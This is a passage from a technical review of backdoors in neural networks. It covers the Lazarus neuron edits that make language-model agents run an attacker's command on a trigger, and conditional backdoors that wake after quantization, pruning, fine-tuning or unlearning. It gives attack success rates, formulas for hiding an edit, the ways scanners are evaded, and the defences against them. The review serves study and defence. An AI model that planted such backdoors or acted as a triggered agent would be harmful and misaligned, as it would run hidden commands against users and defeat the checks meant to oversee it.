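In two of the models, the researchers could silence 128 neurons of the last layer at once and stay below 0.001. The smaller of the two, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, has more than 12,000 neurons in that layer, so seven are easy to spare. A tester has to silence the neurons together, though, because neurons that seem negligible individually can matter in combination. Whether a neuron is dormant also depends on the test text, since one that does nothing on short questions may be needed in a long programming session.

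The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the edited model's predictions on ordinary inputs move by an average of at most

√(κ/2) + ε

where the square root covers the loss of the old neurons and ε, which the attacker can make as small as they like, covers what the new ones still do when the trigger is absent. The proof assumes that each gate can separate its own moment of activation from every ordinary input by a clear margin. The linear classifiers make this plausible but don't establish it. The bound also applies only to the ordinary inputs that the attacker measured.

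### One neuron for each token

A gated neuron's contribution always points in the direction of its down weights, and the activation changes only its size. One neuron can therefore push the model towards one particular token, so a command of seven tokens takes about seven neurons. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers: "One reprogrammed neuron can inject one token."

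The neurons act in sequence. Once the model has written the command's opening token, that token is part of its input, and the next neuron's gate responds to the trigger and the opening token together. Each neuron is inactive at the other positions.

The rule is approximate. With N edited neurons, every contribution is a combination of N down vectors, so at most N contributions can be independent. If a command of P tokens needs P independent contributions, then N must be at least P. But some commands may need fewer, because one direction could work at several positions, or the model might have produced one of the tokens without the edit.

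A limit of a few tokens gives little protection, because a short command can start a longer program stored elsewhere. The possible damage therefore depends on what the agent has permission to do.

### How often the edits work

The researchers used a harmless command that prints a marker. The table shows their results for triggers that the agent reads while working:

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | ASR (%) | Average KL on ordinary inputs |
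|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 | 0.0024 |

More examples mainly made the edit less disruptive in Nemotron and more reliable in Qwen. Part of the gap between the models may come from the tests, since Nemotron worked with only one agent program throughout, while the Qwen evaluation included a program that the attacker hadn't prepared for. On fresh runs of the tasks used to prepare the edit, Qwen's attack success rate was 98.2 percent. The attack on the third model, Gemma-4-31B, was also imperfect when tasks ran to eight steps instead of two. The paper's abstract calls Qwen and Gemma "equally vulnerable", which is too strong.

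These rates come from recorded transcripts. The researchers gave the model a transcript up to the trigger and checked whether its most probable next token was correct. They then supplied the correct token, whatever the model had predicted, and checked its prediction for the next one. If every prediction was correct, a model that always writes its most probable token would produce the command by itself. But agents often choose tokens with some randomness and may write other text before a command.

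In another test, Nemotron wrote freely, for at most two responses per task. The ASR was 98.9 percent for triggers in the request and 98.7 percent for triggers met along the way, so the tests on recorded transcripts hadn't overstated it. But in the tests of triggers met along the way, the command also appeared in 0.14 percent of the untriggered runs, or about 3 of 2,169. It had never appeared without the trigger on the recorded transcripts. TechRadar describes a live demonstration on the same model, with ten edited neurons. The agent repaired a server normally for three turns and then, after an error message, issued the attacker's command.

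The ASR also depends heavily on what counts as success. Agent programs expect commands in different formats, and the researchers tried to cover 15 formats with a single edit of 60 neurons in Qwen. The edited model produced the exact text in 26 percent of triggered transcripts for one program, 75 percent for another, and 40 percent for a program whose format wasn't among the 15. For the program with the lowest rate, 96 of 130 attempts failed, but 88 of those failures got every token of the command right and had errors only in the surrounding punctuation. Counting the command alone would raise the ASR from 26 to 94 percent. A defender might prefer the higher figure, since an attacker may need only a better edit or a more forgiving program to turn those failures into successes.

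Ordinary benchmarks barely register the change. The researchers compared the original Qwen with two edited versions on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks:

| Test | Original (%) | Edited, trigger in request (%) | Edited, trigger met while working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.7 | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

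The drop on Terminal-Bench, from 41 to 37 completed tasks out of 88 with one attempt at each, could easily be due to chance.

The paper reports no tests of the edited models after fine-tuning, quantization or merging, so it is unknown how long the backdoor would last. Unlike the road-sign neuron, a neuron with a silu gate never switches off completely, so further training could shift its weights at least slightly. Fine-pruning, an older defence, deletes neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs and then fine-tunes the model. Lazarus neurons are natural candidates for deletion, but whether a given pruning rule would remove them is also untested.

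### Five traces in the weights

For the attack to work, the edited neurons have to outweigh everything else that influences the choice of token, and that takes large weights. *Lazare, veni foras* derives how large. Suppose there is one neuron per token, and let γ (gamma) be a lower limit on how strong and independent their contributions are. Then every edited neuron satisfies

‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × ‖d‖ ≥ γ / √( ‖h₁‖⁴ + … + ‖h_P‖⁴ )

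where h₁ to h_P are the inputs to the layer as the model writes the P tokens. For a command of one token, with γ = 50 and an input of norm 10, the product must be at least 50/100 = 0.5. If no ordinary neuron in the layer has a product above 0.3, a threshold of 0.3 finds the edited neuron without any knowledge of the trigger. The guarantee weakens if an attacker spreads the edit over more neurons, and real neurons vary too much for one threshold to be enough.

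The researchers' detector therefore combines five features of the last layer. Three follow from the way the attack works, and examine the neuron with the largest down weights. For the other two, which scan every neuron, the researchers consulted a language model that had seen the attack's code. They computed the features for 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones, fitted a simple classifier to 151 of these, and tested it on the remaining 66:

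| Feature | What it measures | Edited checkpoints flagged (of 35) | Clean checkpoints flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | whether the neuron's gate and up weights point the same way | 27 | 4 |
| Token alignment | whether its down weights point towards one token's output vector | 27 | 3 |
| Write magnitude | how unusually large its down weights are | 25 | 5 |
| Three-projection sum | how unusual the product of the three sizes is in any neuron | 29 | 14 |
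| Rank agreement | whether any neuron is near the top or bottom in all three sizes | 30 | 10 |
| All five | – | 32 | 3 |

The combined detector thus catches 91.4 percent of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flags 9.7 percent of the clean ones (3 of 31). Neither figure is precise with so few checkpoints. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 26 percent.

The test was also fairly easy, because the edited checkpoints in it closely resembled those the classifier had learned from. All of them come from three base models, and most differ only in how the researchers tuned the attack. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the classifier only on this family of edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the company Exabeam, complained that Microsoft's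 announcement gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The paper does give the rates. Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a detector would catch an attacker who designs around it, and that objection still stands. The detector also doesn't replace scanners for backdoors that a model learned in training, such as the scanner announced in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

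### Audits by language models

The researchers also had two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, inspect all 217 checkpoints. Each audit was a fresh session of up to two hours with one checkpoint. The auditor could examine the weights and run the model, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about the trigger, the command or the location of the edit. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined":

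| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra never declared a checkpoint clean. The checkpoints it flagged were nearly always edited, but a user checking whether a model is safe to install would get no answer for almost any clean model. Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 of the 103 clean checkpoints, but it also cleared 47 (41 percent) of the edited ones. The "no decision" column includes four audits that failed to finish.

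An earlier trial with Claude Opus 5 shows how such audits go wrong. One of its two sessions found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of them. The other session examined the unedited Nemotron and reported tampering because it found an unusually large activation of a kind common in healthy language models.

### When edited checkpoints are rare

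In these tests, about half the checkpoints were edited. On a public hub, the share is presumably far smaller, which changes what a warning means. Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 is edited and that a hub scans 100,000 of them. Of the 100 edited ones, the five-feature detector flags about 91. Of the 99,900 clean ones, it flags 3 in 31, or about 9,668. The share of flagged checkpoints that really are edited is:

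91 / (91 + 9,668) = 0.9 percent

So about 99 of every 100 warnings are false. The same calculation for the two language models, counting only the verdict "tampered" as a warning, gives:

| Detector | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Flagged checkpoints that are edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features | 91 | 9,668 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 970 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | 1,940 | 2.8 |

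Astra misses more edits than the five-feature detector, but its warnings are more informative because it rarely flags clean checkpoints. The five-feature detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent for half its warnings to be correct, and 31 clean checkpoints, or even 103, are too few to verify a rate that low.

The scan is still useful for deciding what to examine next. The chance that a checkpoint has been edited rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100 if the scan gives a warning, and falls to about 1 in 10,500 if it doesn't. A hub could run the fast scan on every checkpoint and reserve slower checks for the tenth that it flags.

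The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption. Microsoft has not observed attackers using the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. This is limited reassurance, because an attack in progress could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Comparison with a reference model

All of these detectors have to estimate what the weights were before the edit. A defender with a reference model, a trusted copy of the original weights, can subtract those weights from the suspect checkpoint's. If the checkpoint is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference is a warning, and a hash is enough to reveal it. Comparing the weights is more useful when someone has legitimately changed the model, as with many checkpoints on public hubs.

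Fine-tuning changes a great many weights a little, while Lazarus changes a few weight vectors a lot. Take a layer of 12,000 neurons. Fine-tuning moves the weights of each by 0.02, and an attacker moves those of seven neurons by 0.83. The overall distance from the original is the same in both cases:

fine-tuning: √(12,000 × 0.02²) = 2.19

edit: √(7 × 0.83²) = 2.20

The defender therefore needs to look at how concentrated the change is, for example by calculating what share of the total squared change belongs to the seven neurons that moved most:

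| What happened to the layer | Share of the change in seven neurons (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.06 |
| Edit only | 100 |
| Fine-tuning and edit | about 50 |

The edit is conspicuous even on top of fine-tuning. Real fine-tuning spreads its changes less evenly than this, so a defender would have to measure how concentrated normal changes are in untampered checkpoints. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and again after each update. Papailiopoulos calls this the reliable way to detect such edits, though he says no scan can prove a model safe. *Lazare, veni foras* also recommends the comparison but does not measure how well it works on fine-tuned or quantized models.

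The method also has inherent limits. The defender must have the right original, and a dishonest publisher can name the wrong one or none. If the original already contains the backdoor, the subtraction cancels it out. If an attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, it may be spread over many weights, and the difference would then look much like that of an honest fine-tune.

### Signed provenance

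To choose a reference model, a defender has to know where a checkpoint came from. A publisher can record this in a signed manifest, which lists the model's origin, its earlier versions and the fine-tuning steps in between. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the files have changed. An intruder who replaces a model can also replace the checksum beside it, but can't produce a new signature without the private key. *Lazare, veni foras* mentions two existing schemes. One is AIBOM, from the security foundation OWASP. The other is C2PA, which began as a way to authenticate photographs and other media and now also covers models and training data. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Microsoft is working on signatures and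 automatic weight analysis for Foundry, its platform for AI models.

Like a hash, a signature doesn't show that the model is safe. If an insider, or an intruder who has taken over an account or a development pipeline, edits the weights before the company signs them, the backdoored model will have a valid signature. For outsourced training, Hong and colleagues suggest a stronger check, a cryptographic proof that the trainer carried out the agreed computation. This would rule out edits by hand but not poisoned data, which a trainer can process exactly as agreed.

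Checking a model's file also can't protect the copy running in memory. A memory fault, accidental or induced by an attacker, can alter a single weight after the file has passed its integrity check. The file on disk still matches its signature, so only a later check of the weights in memory could reveal the change.

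## Backdoors that appear only after the model is changed

Users also change a model's weights on purpose. They compress a checkpoint to fit a phone or a cheaper server, fine-tune it for their own task, or remove what it learned from a customer's records. An attacker can plant a conditional backdoor, which doesn't respond to its trigger in the published checkpoint and starts to work only after a change like these. Testing the downloaded file can therefore miss it.

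### Many weights, one stored value

Quantization divides each weight w by a step size s, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and stores that number as a code:

code = round(w / s)

restored weight = code × s

With a step of 0.5, every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 gets the code 1 and comes back as 0.5. Suppose that a trigger sets three inputs of a neuron to 1, that ordinary pictures set at most one of them to 1, and that the backdoor works if the weighted sum exceeds 1.2:

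| Version | Weights | Sum with trigger | Backdoor works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, full precision | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 | no |
| Model B, full precision | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.1 | yes |
| A or B after rounding | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | yes |

A and B compress to the same model, but testing at full precision would reveal a backdoor only in B, so the attacker publishes A. On ordinary pictures, the sum never exceeds 0.7 in any version, and clean accuracy doesn't change.

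Real quantization steps are finer. If the largest weight is 1, a common 8-bit scheme has a step of 1/127, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.004. To raise the sum by more than 0.3, an attacker would have to make the rounding errors of at least 77 weights add up in the same direction. With 4 bits the step is 1/7, and five weights are enough.

### The smallest change that flips an answer

How far do weights have to move before a model changes its answer? Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive an exact answer for changes to a single layer:

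smallest weight change = Δ × Z†

Z holds the activations that enter the layer, with one column per input. Δ holds the changes to the layer's output that would make the network give the new answers. The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that don't have an ordinary one. For one input z, the size of the weight change is ‖Δ‖ / ‖z‖.

For example, the last layer of the road-sign classifier might score a stop sign 4 for stop and 1 for speed limit, with activations of 3 and 4 entering the layer. The smallest change in the scores that closes this gap lowers the stop score by 1.5 and raises the speed-limit score by 1.5. This change in scores has norm ‖Δ‖ = 2.12 and the activations have norm ‖z‖ = 5, so the smallest weight change that produces it has norm 2.12 / 5 = 0.42. It adds 0.18 and 0.24 to the two weights of the speed-limit score, which raises that score by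 0.18 × 3 + 0.24 × 4 = 1.5, and subtracts the same amounts from the weights of the stop score. The two scores are then tied, and any larger change in the same direction makes the classifier answer speed limit.

A backdoor has to change the answer on triggered inputs and leave it alone on ordinary ones, which can require a much larger weight change than altering the triggered answer without that constraint. Suppose the trigger changes the activations from (3, 4) to (3, 5). Raising the speed-limit score by 1.5 on the triggered input, ignoring the effect on the ordinary one, takes a weight change with a norm of 0.26. If the score on the ordinary input must also stay the same, the two weights have to change by −2 and +1.5, which has a norm of 2.5, nearly ten times as large. The more a trigger's activations resemble ordinary ones, the larger the change an attacker needs.

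For earlier layers, the calculation works backwards from the desired scores to the layer's output, so it assumes that the later layers are invertible, at least near the current values. Many networks don't meet this assumption. Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that does. They trained one layer at a time to flip an answer, and every successful change was larger than the calculated minimum.

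### When compression is too mild to activate anything

A second result covers any architecture and changes in several layers at once, but gives only a lower limit. Call the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score the margin. A change in the weights can flip the answer only if

margin ≤ √2 × L × ‖weight change‖

where L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much a change in the weights can be magnified in the scores. In the last-layer example, L is 5 and the margin is 3, so the change must be at least 3 / (√2 × 5) = 0.42, the same as the exact answer.

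This gives a compression threshold. If compression moves the weights by less than margin / (√2 × L), it can't activate a backdoor on that input. Evans and Tanner checked this on one image and a ResNet18, a common image network, with a backdoor designed to appear after pruning. The margin before pruning was 2.55:

| Weights pruned (%) | √2 × L × weight change | Margin after pruning | Answer changed? |
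|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.61 | 2.55 | no |
| 11 | 5.40 | 2.55 | no |
| 12 | 10.76 | 2.55 | no |
| 16 | 57.77 | 1.23 | no |
| 17 | 72.87 | −2.83 | yes |

At 10 percent, the limit of 1.61 is below the margin, so the answer can't change. From 11 percent, the answer could change in theory, but it changed only at 17 percent.

The threshold has two weaknesses as a safety certificate. First, Evans and Tanner estimated L from the slope at particular settings of the weights, but a strict guarantee needs a value that holds everywhere between the original and the pruned model. Second, each threshold applies to a single input, so to rule out a backdoor, a defender would need the margins on triggered inputs and would therefore need to know the trigger. The method is more practical for finding the layers where compression is most likely to change an answer. In Phi-2, the small language model mentioned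 earlier, the later layers were the most sensitive.

### Quantization, pruning and low-rank compression in practice

To see whether such backdoors work, Evans and Tanner trained image networks to classify triggered pictures correctly at full precision and as the attacker's class after compression. The quantization tests repeat an attack first published in 2021. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over five runs, in percent:

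| Network | CIFAR-10, 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Tiny-ImageNet, 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.8 | 91.8 | 78.2 | 0.8 | 96.8 | 93.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 11.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 0.6 | 97.9 | 99.2 |
| ResNet18 | 24.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| VGG16 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 90.3 | 0.8 | 73.4 | 98.7 |

The 32-bit attack success rates on CIFAR-10 make the backdoors look more visible than they are, because even a perfect clean model scores 10 percent there, compared with 0.5 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Only the ResNet18 backdoor is clearly visible before compression. Attack success rose sharply at 8 bits except on VGG16. The VGG16 backdoor activated only at 4 bits on CIFAR-10, and its Tiny-ImageNet results varied so much between runs that the attack must have failed in at least one. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points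 at 8 bits in every case.

Pruning also activated backdoors, though the amount of pruning needed differed between networks. On CIFAR-10, removing the smallest 10 percent of weights raised the attack success rate on VGG16 from 12 to 92 percent. On MobileNetV2, the rate was still 16 percent with 20 percent of weights removed, and reached 95 percent only with 50 percent removed. A user who tested one level of pruning and deployed another could miss the backdoor.

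Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one. It splits the matrix into components, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output, and keeps only the strongest k. The margin then falls by

Σ σᵢ × (δ · uᵢ) × (vᵢ · z), summed over the discarded components

where σᵢ is the strength of a component, vᵢ its input pattern, uᵢ its output pattern, and δ the direction in which the correct class gains on its rival. If the fall is larger than the original margin, the answer flips. An attacker can thus store the backdoor in a strong component and a counterweight in a weak one. Suppose that on a triggered picture the strong components give a margin of −2 and the weak one adds 3. The full model has a margin of 1 and answers correctly, but compression discards the counterweight and the margin drops to −2. If the weak component doesn't respond to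 ordinary pictures, discarding it changes nothing else.

In the experiments, very mild compression of the last layer alone was enough to activate the backdoor. Reducing the layer's rank from 10 to 8 on CIFAR-10 raised the attack success rate from about 10 percent to between 96 and 98 percent. Reducing it from 200 to 190 on Tiny-ImageNet raised the success rate from below 1 percent to about 99 percent. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points.

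The language-model results are weaker. Evans and Tanner fine-tuned Phi-2 to answer questions about short passages and measured how often a trigger in the question produced the attacker's answer:

| Change to Phi-2 | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank compression, 2,560 to 1,500 | 45.5 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Pruning of 20 percent | 32.0 | 99.3 | 90.0 | 64.5 |

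These backdoors were already partly active in the published checkpoint, so testing it could have found them. The pruned model also lost 25 points of accuracy, which a user would probably notice, compared with 2.5 points for a model with an ordinary backdoor.

### Activation by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data usually weakens a backdoor, but an attacker can plan for it. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, simulate the user's fine-tuning on public pictures and choose the published weights by their effect at the end of the simulation. The attacker minimises a sum of three terms:

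attack error after simulated fine-tuning + λᵤ × ordinary error after it + λₛ × difference from a clean model before it

The two λs set how much the second and third terms count. For example, if a backdoor works whenever one weight is above 1, and fine-tuning typically raises that weight by 0.2, the attacker publishes the model with the weight at 0.9. The attacker has to predict the direction and rough size of the shift, which is easier than guessing the user's data.

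In the main tests, the victim adapted a vision model with LoRA to one of five datasets. With ImageNet as the attacker's only data, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 1 percent before fine-tuning and above 99 percent afterward on all five. The ASR of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell from more than 90 percent to between 4 and 64 percent. The paper's claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's task is a little too strong, because the method relies on target concepts, such as "dog", that the model represents similarly across datasets. LoRA also leaves the original weights unchanged, which makes the outcome easier to predict than when fine-tuning changes all of them.

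Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case, in which fine-tuning changes every layer, in *Poison-then-Hide*. Some earlier attacks had assumed that users leave part of the model fixed, and the attack success rate (ASR) of one of them fell from 99 percent to zero when all layers changed. The new attack first trains the model on the ordinary task and the backdoor together, then trains it to stop responding to the trigger. For a ResNet50 and RESISC, a set of aerial photographs, the ASR was 99.5 percent after the first stage, 0.01 percent in the published model, and 87 percent after the victim fine-tuned it on clean data.

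The published model also classified only 2 percent of the clean aerial photographs correctly, about the same as guessing among 45 classes. A user can't meaningfully test a model on a task it hasn't yet learned, so this kind of backdoor is hard to catch before adaptation, even for someone who suspects the right trigger.

Jin and colleagues add a stricter measure than the ASR:

flip rate = pictures the trigger moves into the target class / pictures that don't belong to it

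The numerator of the flip rate includes a picture only if the model put it in a class other than the target when the trigger was absent. The flip rate therefore differs greatly from the attack success rate (ASR) when there are few classes. On microscope images labelled "tumour" or "no tumour", an older attack had an ASR of 57 percent but a flip rate of only 1.9 percent, so the trigger did almost nothing. The new attack had an ASR of 92 percent and a flip rate of 72 percent.

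Unlike Li and colleagues, Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker can guess the kind of task and obtain similar data. The flip rate was 87 percent for ResNet50 and 49 percent for CLIP when the attacker prepared with RESISC and the victim used a different collection of aerial photographs. It was 0.04 when the attacker prepared with house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits. A single run with LoRA gave an attack success rate of 55 percent.

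### Activation by prompt learning

In visual prompt learning, the user adapts a model to a new task without changing its weights. An algorithm learns a border of coloured pixels to put around every picture, and a fixed table translates the model's old labels into the new ones. A model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes can then sort house numbers, for example. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that activate only when a picture has both a learned border and a trigger. The attacker alternates between learning a border as the victim would and training the weights to respond to the trigger with that border in place.

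The table shows results for ResNet50 after the victim had learned a border. The figures for a clean model use the same triggered pictures:

| Victim's task | ASR, clean model (%) | ASR, backdoored model (%) | Clean accuracy, clean model (%) | Clean accuracy, backdoored model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.4 | 98.7 | 51.6 | 91.0 |
| House numbers | 23.0 | 99.2 | 57.9 | 93.2 |
| Satellite images | 10.7 | 96.9 | 75.7 | 95.5 |

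The backdoored model is much better at the victim's task because the attacker's training included pictures from that task. This makes the model attractive, though a suspicious buyer might wonder why a general-purpose model is so good at one task. The model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2 to 72.0 percent, and anyone could notice the drop by checking the published figure for the original model.

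Before adaptation, the reported ASR was 0.10 percent, the same as for a clean model. It isn't directly comparable with the 99 percent afterwards, because Yang and colleagues measured it on triggered ImageNet pictures and the original 1,000 labels, where a perfect clean model would score exactly 0.10 percent. It shows that the trigger alone doesn't disturb the original task. This test doesn't measure how the model treats triggered pictures from the victim's task without a border.

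The attack still reached 97 percent when the victim learned a patch instead of a border. It reached 79 percent when the attacker prepared with photographs of faces and the victim used CIFAR-10, but the adapted model's accuracy was 11.5 percent, too low to be useful. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that the attack also depends on the victim using the recommended table of labels, and that researchers know of no use of the attack outside the laboratory. It also reports that two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, failed to flag any of the six poisoned models they examined. A third, MNTD, caught the models of one design but missed most of the others.

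### Activation by unlearning

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training records from a trained model, for example after a privacy request. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who contributes two sets of correctly labelled pictures to the training data. One set teaches the model to associate a trigger with the target class, and the other set, called the camouflage, counteracts that association. The attacker later asks the model's owner to delete some of the camouflage, and the backdoor begins to work. Earlier versions of this attack needed false labels or the deletion of other people's records. In this version the attacker withdraws only their own data, and the owner may be legally required to allow it.

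### When quantization breaks the scanner

Quantization can cause trouble even if the backdoor works at every precision. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted ordinary BadNets backdoors in two ResNet-18 models and ran five published defences on each at 32, 8 and 4 bits. Four of the defences found nothing at any precision. Neural Cleanse was the only one that ever raised an alarm:

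| Data | Precision | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | 90.8 | 99.8 | detected |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 bits | 90.8 | 99.8 | missed |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 52.7 | 91.0 | missed |
| German road signs | 32 bits | 96.0 | 99.4 | detected |
| German road signs | 8 bits | 96.0 | 99.4 | missed |
| German road signs | 4 bits | 95.6 | 99.3 | detected |

The paper's main claim is that 8-bit quantization reduces the detection rate of all five defences to zero. This is accurate, but only one of them had detected any backdoors before quantization, and only on two models. Pandey and Ye used the defences' standard settings and acknowledge that more tuning might have helped.

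On the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse could reach the backdoored class with a change of size 215.6 to the pictures, against a median of 282.1 across the classes. On the 8-bit model, the size was exactly 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding creates flat regions that give the search no direction to follow. But 4-bit rounding is coarser, and the scanner still worked on the 4-bit road-sign model. The two tests also used different software, which ran the 8-bit model in real 8-bit arithmetic but the 4-bit model in 32-bit arithmetic with rounded weights. The failure at 8 bits may therefore come from the arithmetic rather than the rounding. If so, a defender could load the rounded weights into a 32-bit model and scan that. Nobody has reported trying this on these models.

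Pandey and Ye recommend scanning a model before quantizing it. This is good advice for a backdoor that works at every precision, but it is too early to detect one that quantization activates. Only their other recommendation, testing a defence on the exact configuration the user will deploy, covers both cases.

### Defences and the changes they cover

Some defences act on the compression step. EFRAP chooses whether to round each weight up or down, instead of always rounding to the nearest value. In the example with three weights of 0.3, rounding one of them down to 0 gives a sum of 1.0 with the trigger, and the backdoor stays off. LACPDA pulls the quantized model's behaviour back towards the original's. Both defences are specialised. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues tried them on an ordinary BadNets backdoor, and the ASR was still 96 percent with EFRAP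 and 83 percent with LACPDA.

Their own method, LMR, is meant for both kinds. It makes a copy of the model unlearn its task on a few clean pictures and takes the class that remains most probable as the likely target. It then trains the model to keep that class's score well below the others on clean pictures, prunes the connections to that class that changed most, and fine-tunes briefly. This fits the theory of Evans and Tanner, in which compression must move the weights further to flip an answer when the margin is larger. However, LMR widens the margins on clean pictures, and the margins on triggered pictures may not grow as much.

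LMR cut the BadNets backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) to 0.4 percent. The team also tested defences against three conditional backdoors, two activated by quantization and one by pruning. They applied each defence to the original model, then measured the ASR after 8-bit quantization or after pruning half the weights, and report that LMR remained effective. The tests did not cover 4-bit quantization, low-rank compression, fine-tuning or unlearning.

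For backdoors activated by fine-tuning, a low ASR straight after a defence means little. Jin and colleagues applied several defences to their published ResNet50 and then let the victim fine-tune it on clean data:

| Defence | ASR after the defence (%) | ASR after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 87.1 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.2 | 60.5 |
| MIMIC, with a pruned model as reference | 3.8 | 47.5 |
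| MIMIC, with a clean model as reference | 0.3 | 19.9 |

MIMIC retrains the suspect model with guidance from a reference model. It worked best when the reference model was clean, but a user who already has a clean model could use that instead. Applying the defences after the victim's fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. Fine-Pruning cut the attack success rate from 87 to 20 percent, but accuracy fell from 93 to 62 percent. Further fine-tuning restored the accuracy but also raised the attack success rate to 48 percent.

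One defence did succeed, though it works only on CLIP models. CLIP-Inspector reconstructs a trigger and uses it to repair the model. It flagged all five attacked models and reduced the attack success rate to 2.2 percent, with a clean accuracy of 95 percent.

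## Scanning weights compared with scanning inputs

CLIP-Inspector detects a backdoor by constructing an input that sets it off. Other detectors examine the weights for traces the backdoor left, sometimes without running the model. The detectors a defender can use depend on what they have besides the downloaded file, such as a few hundred clean pictures or a collection of similar models.

### Reconstructing the trigger

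Neural Cleanse, which dates from 2019, takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest change to the pictures that leads to it. The change consists of a pattern and a mask, m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel:

changed picture = (1 − m) × picture + m × pattern

An optimiser adjusts the pattern and the mask to minimise

error in producing the target label + λ × sum of the mask values

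where λ sets how much the size of the mask counts. A backdoor gives the search a shortcut, so the attacker's class should need a much smaller mask than the others. The scanner measures how much smaller:

anomaly score = (median mask size − mask size) / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

The constant makes the denominator comparable with a standard deviation. Suppose the road-sign classifier has ten classes. The search reaches "speed limit" with a mask of 4 pixels and the other nine signs with masks of 52, 55, 58, 60, 60, 62, 65, 68 and 70. The median size is 60 and the median distance from it is 5, so the speed-limit class scores 56/7.4 = 7.6, far above the usual threshold of 2. If there were only two classes, with masks of 4 and 60 pixels, both sizes would be 28 from the median and the smaller mask would score 0.67. Any two different sizes give that same score, so the test can't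 flag a two-class model.

The defender needs the weights, some clean pictures and a manageable list of possible outputs. They don't need to know the trigger, but the search assumes that it is a small patch, which isn't true of WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole picture. Later scanners search more widely. FeatureRE looks for a trigger among the network's internal activations, and Unicorn also learns what kind of transformation the trigger might be. A wider search can also find more apparent triggers in clean models. Xu, Koffas and colleagues report that Unicorn tended to name every class as a backdoor target, even in models trained only on clean data.

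### Stimulating and removing neurons

ABS, also from 2019, raises the activation of one neuron inside the network, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether different pictures all switch to the same label. In the road-sign classifier, holding the Trojan neuron at 0.5 has the same effect as the trigger.

Clean networks also have neurons that favour one label, such as one that responds to a red border. ABS therefore tries to construct a small input pattern that produces the suspicious activation, and flags the network only if that pattern forces the label on many pictures. ABS needs only a few clean pictures, but it can miss a backdoor that relies on many neurons together to force the label.

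Pruning methods find and delete suspicious neurons. Fine-Pruning targets dormant ones. ANP disturbs the weights to cause as many errors as possible, then deletes the neurons most sensitive to the disturbance. RNP makes the model unlearn its ordinary task and then recover it, which exposes neurons that the task doesn't use. All three methods need clean data.

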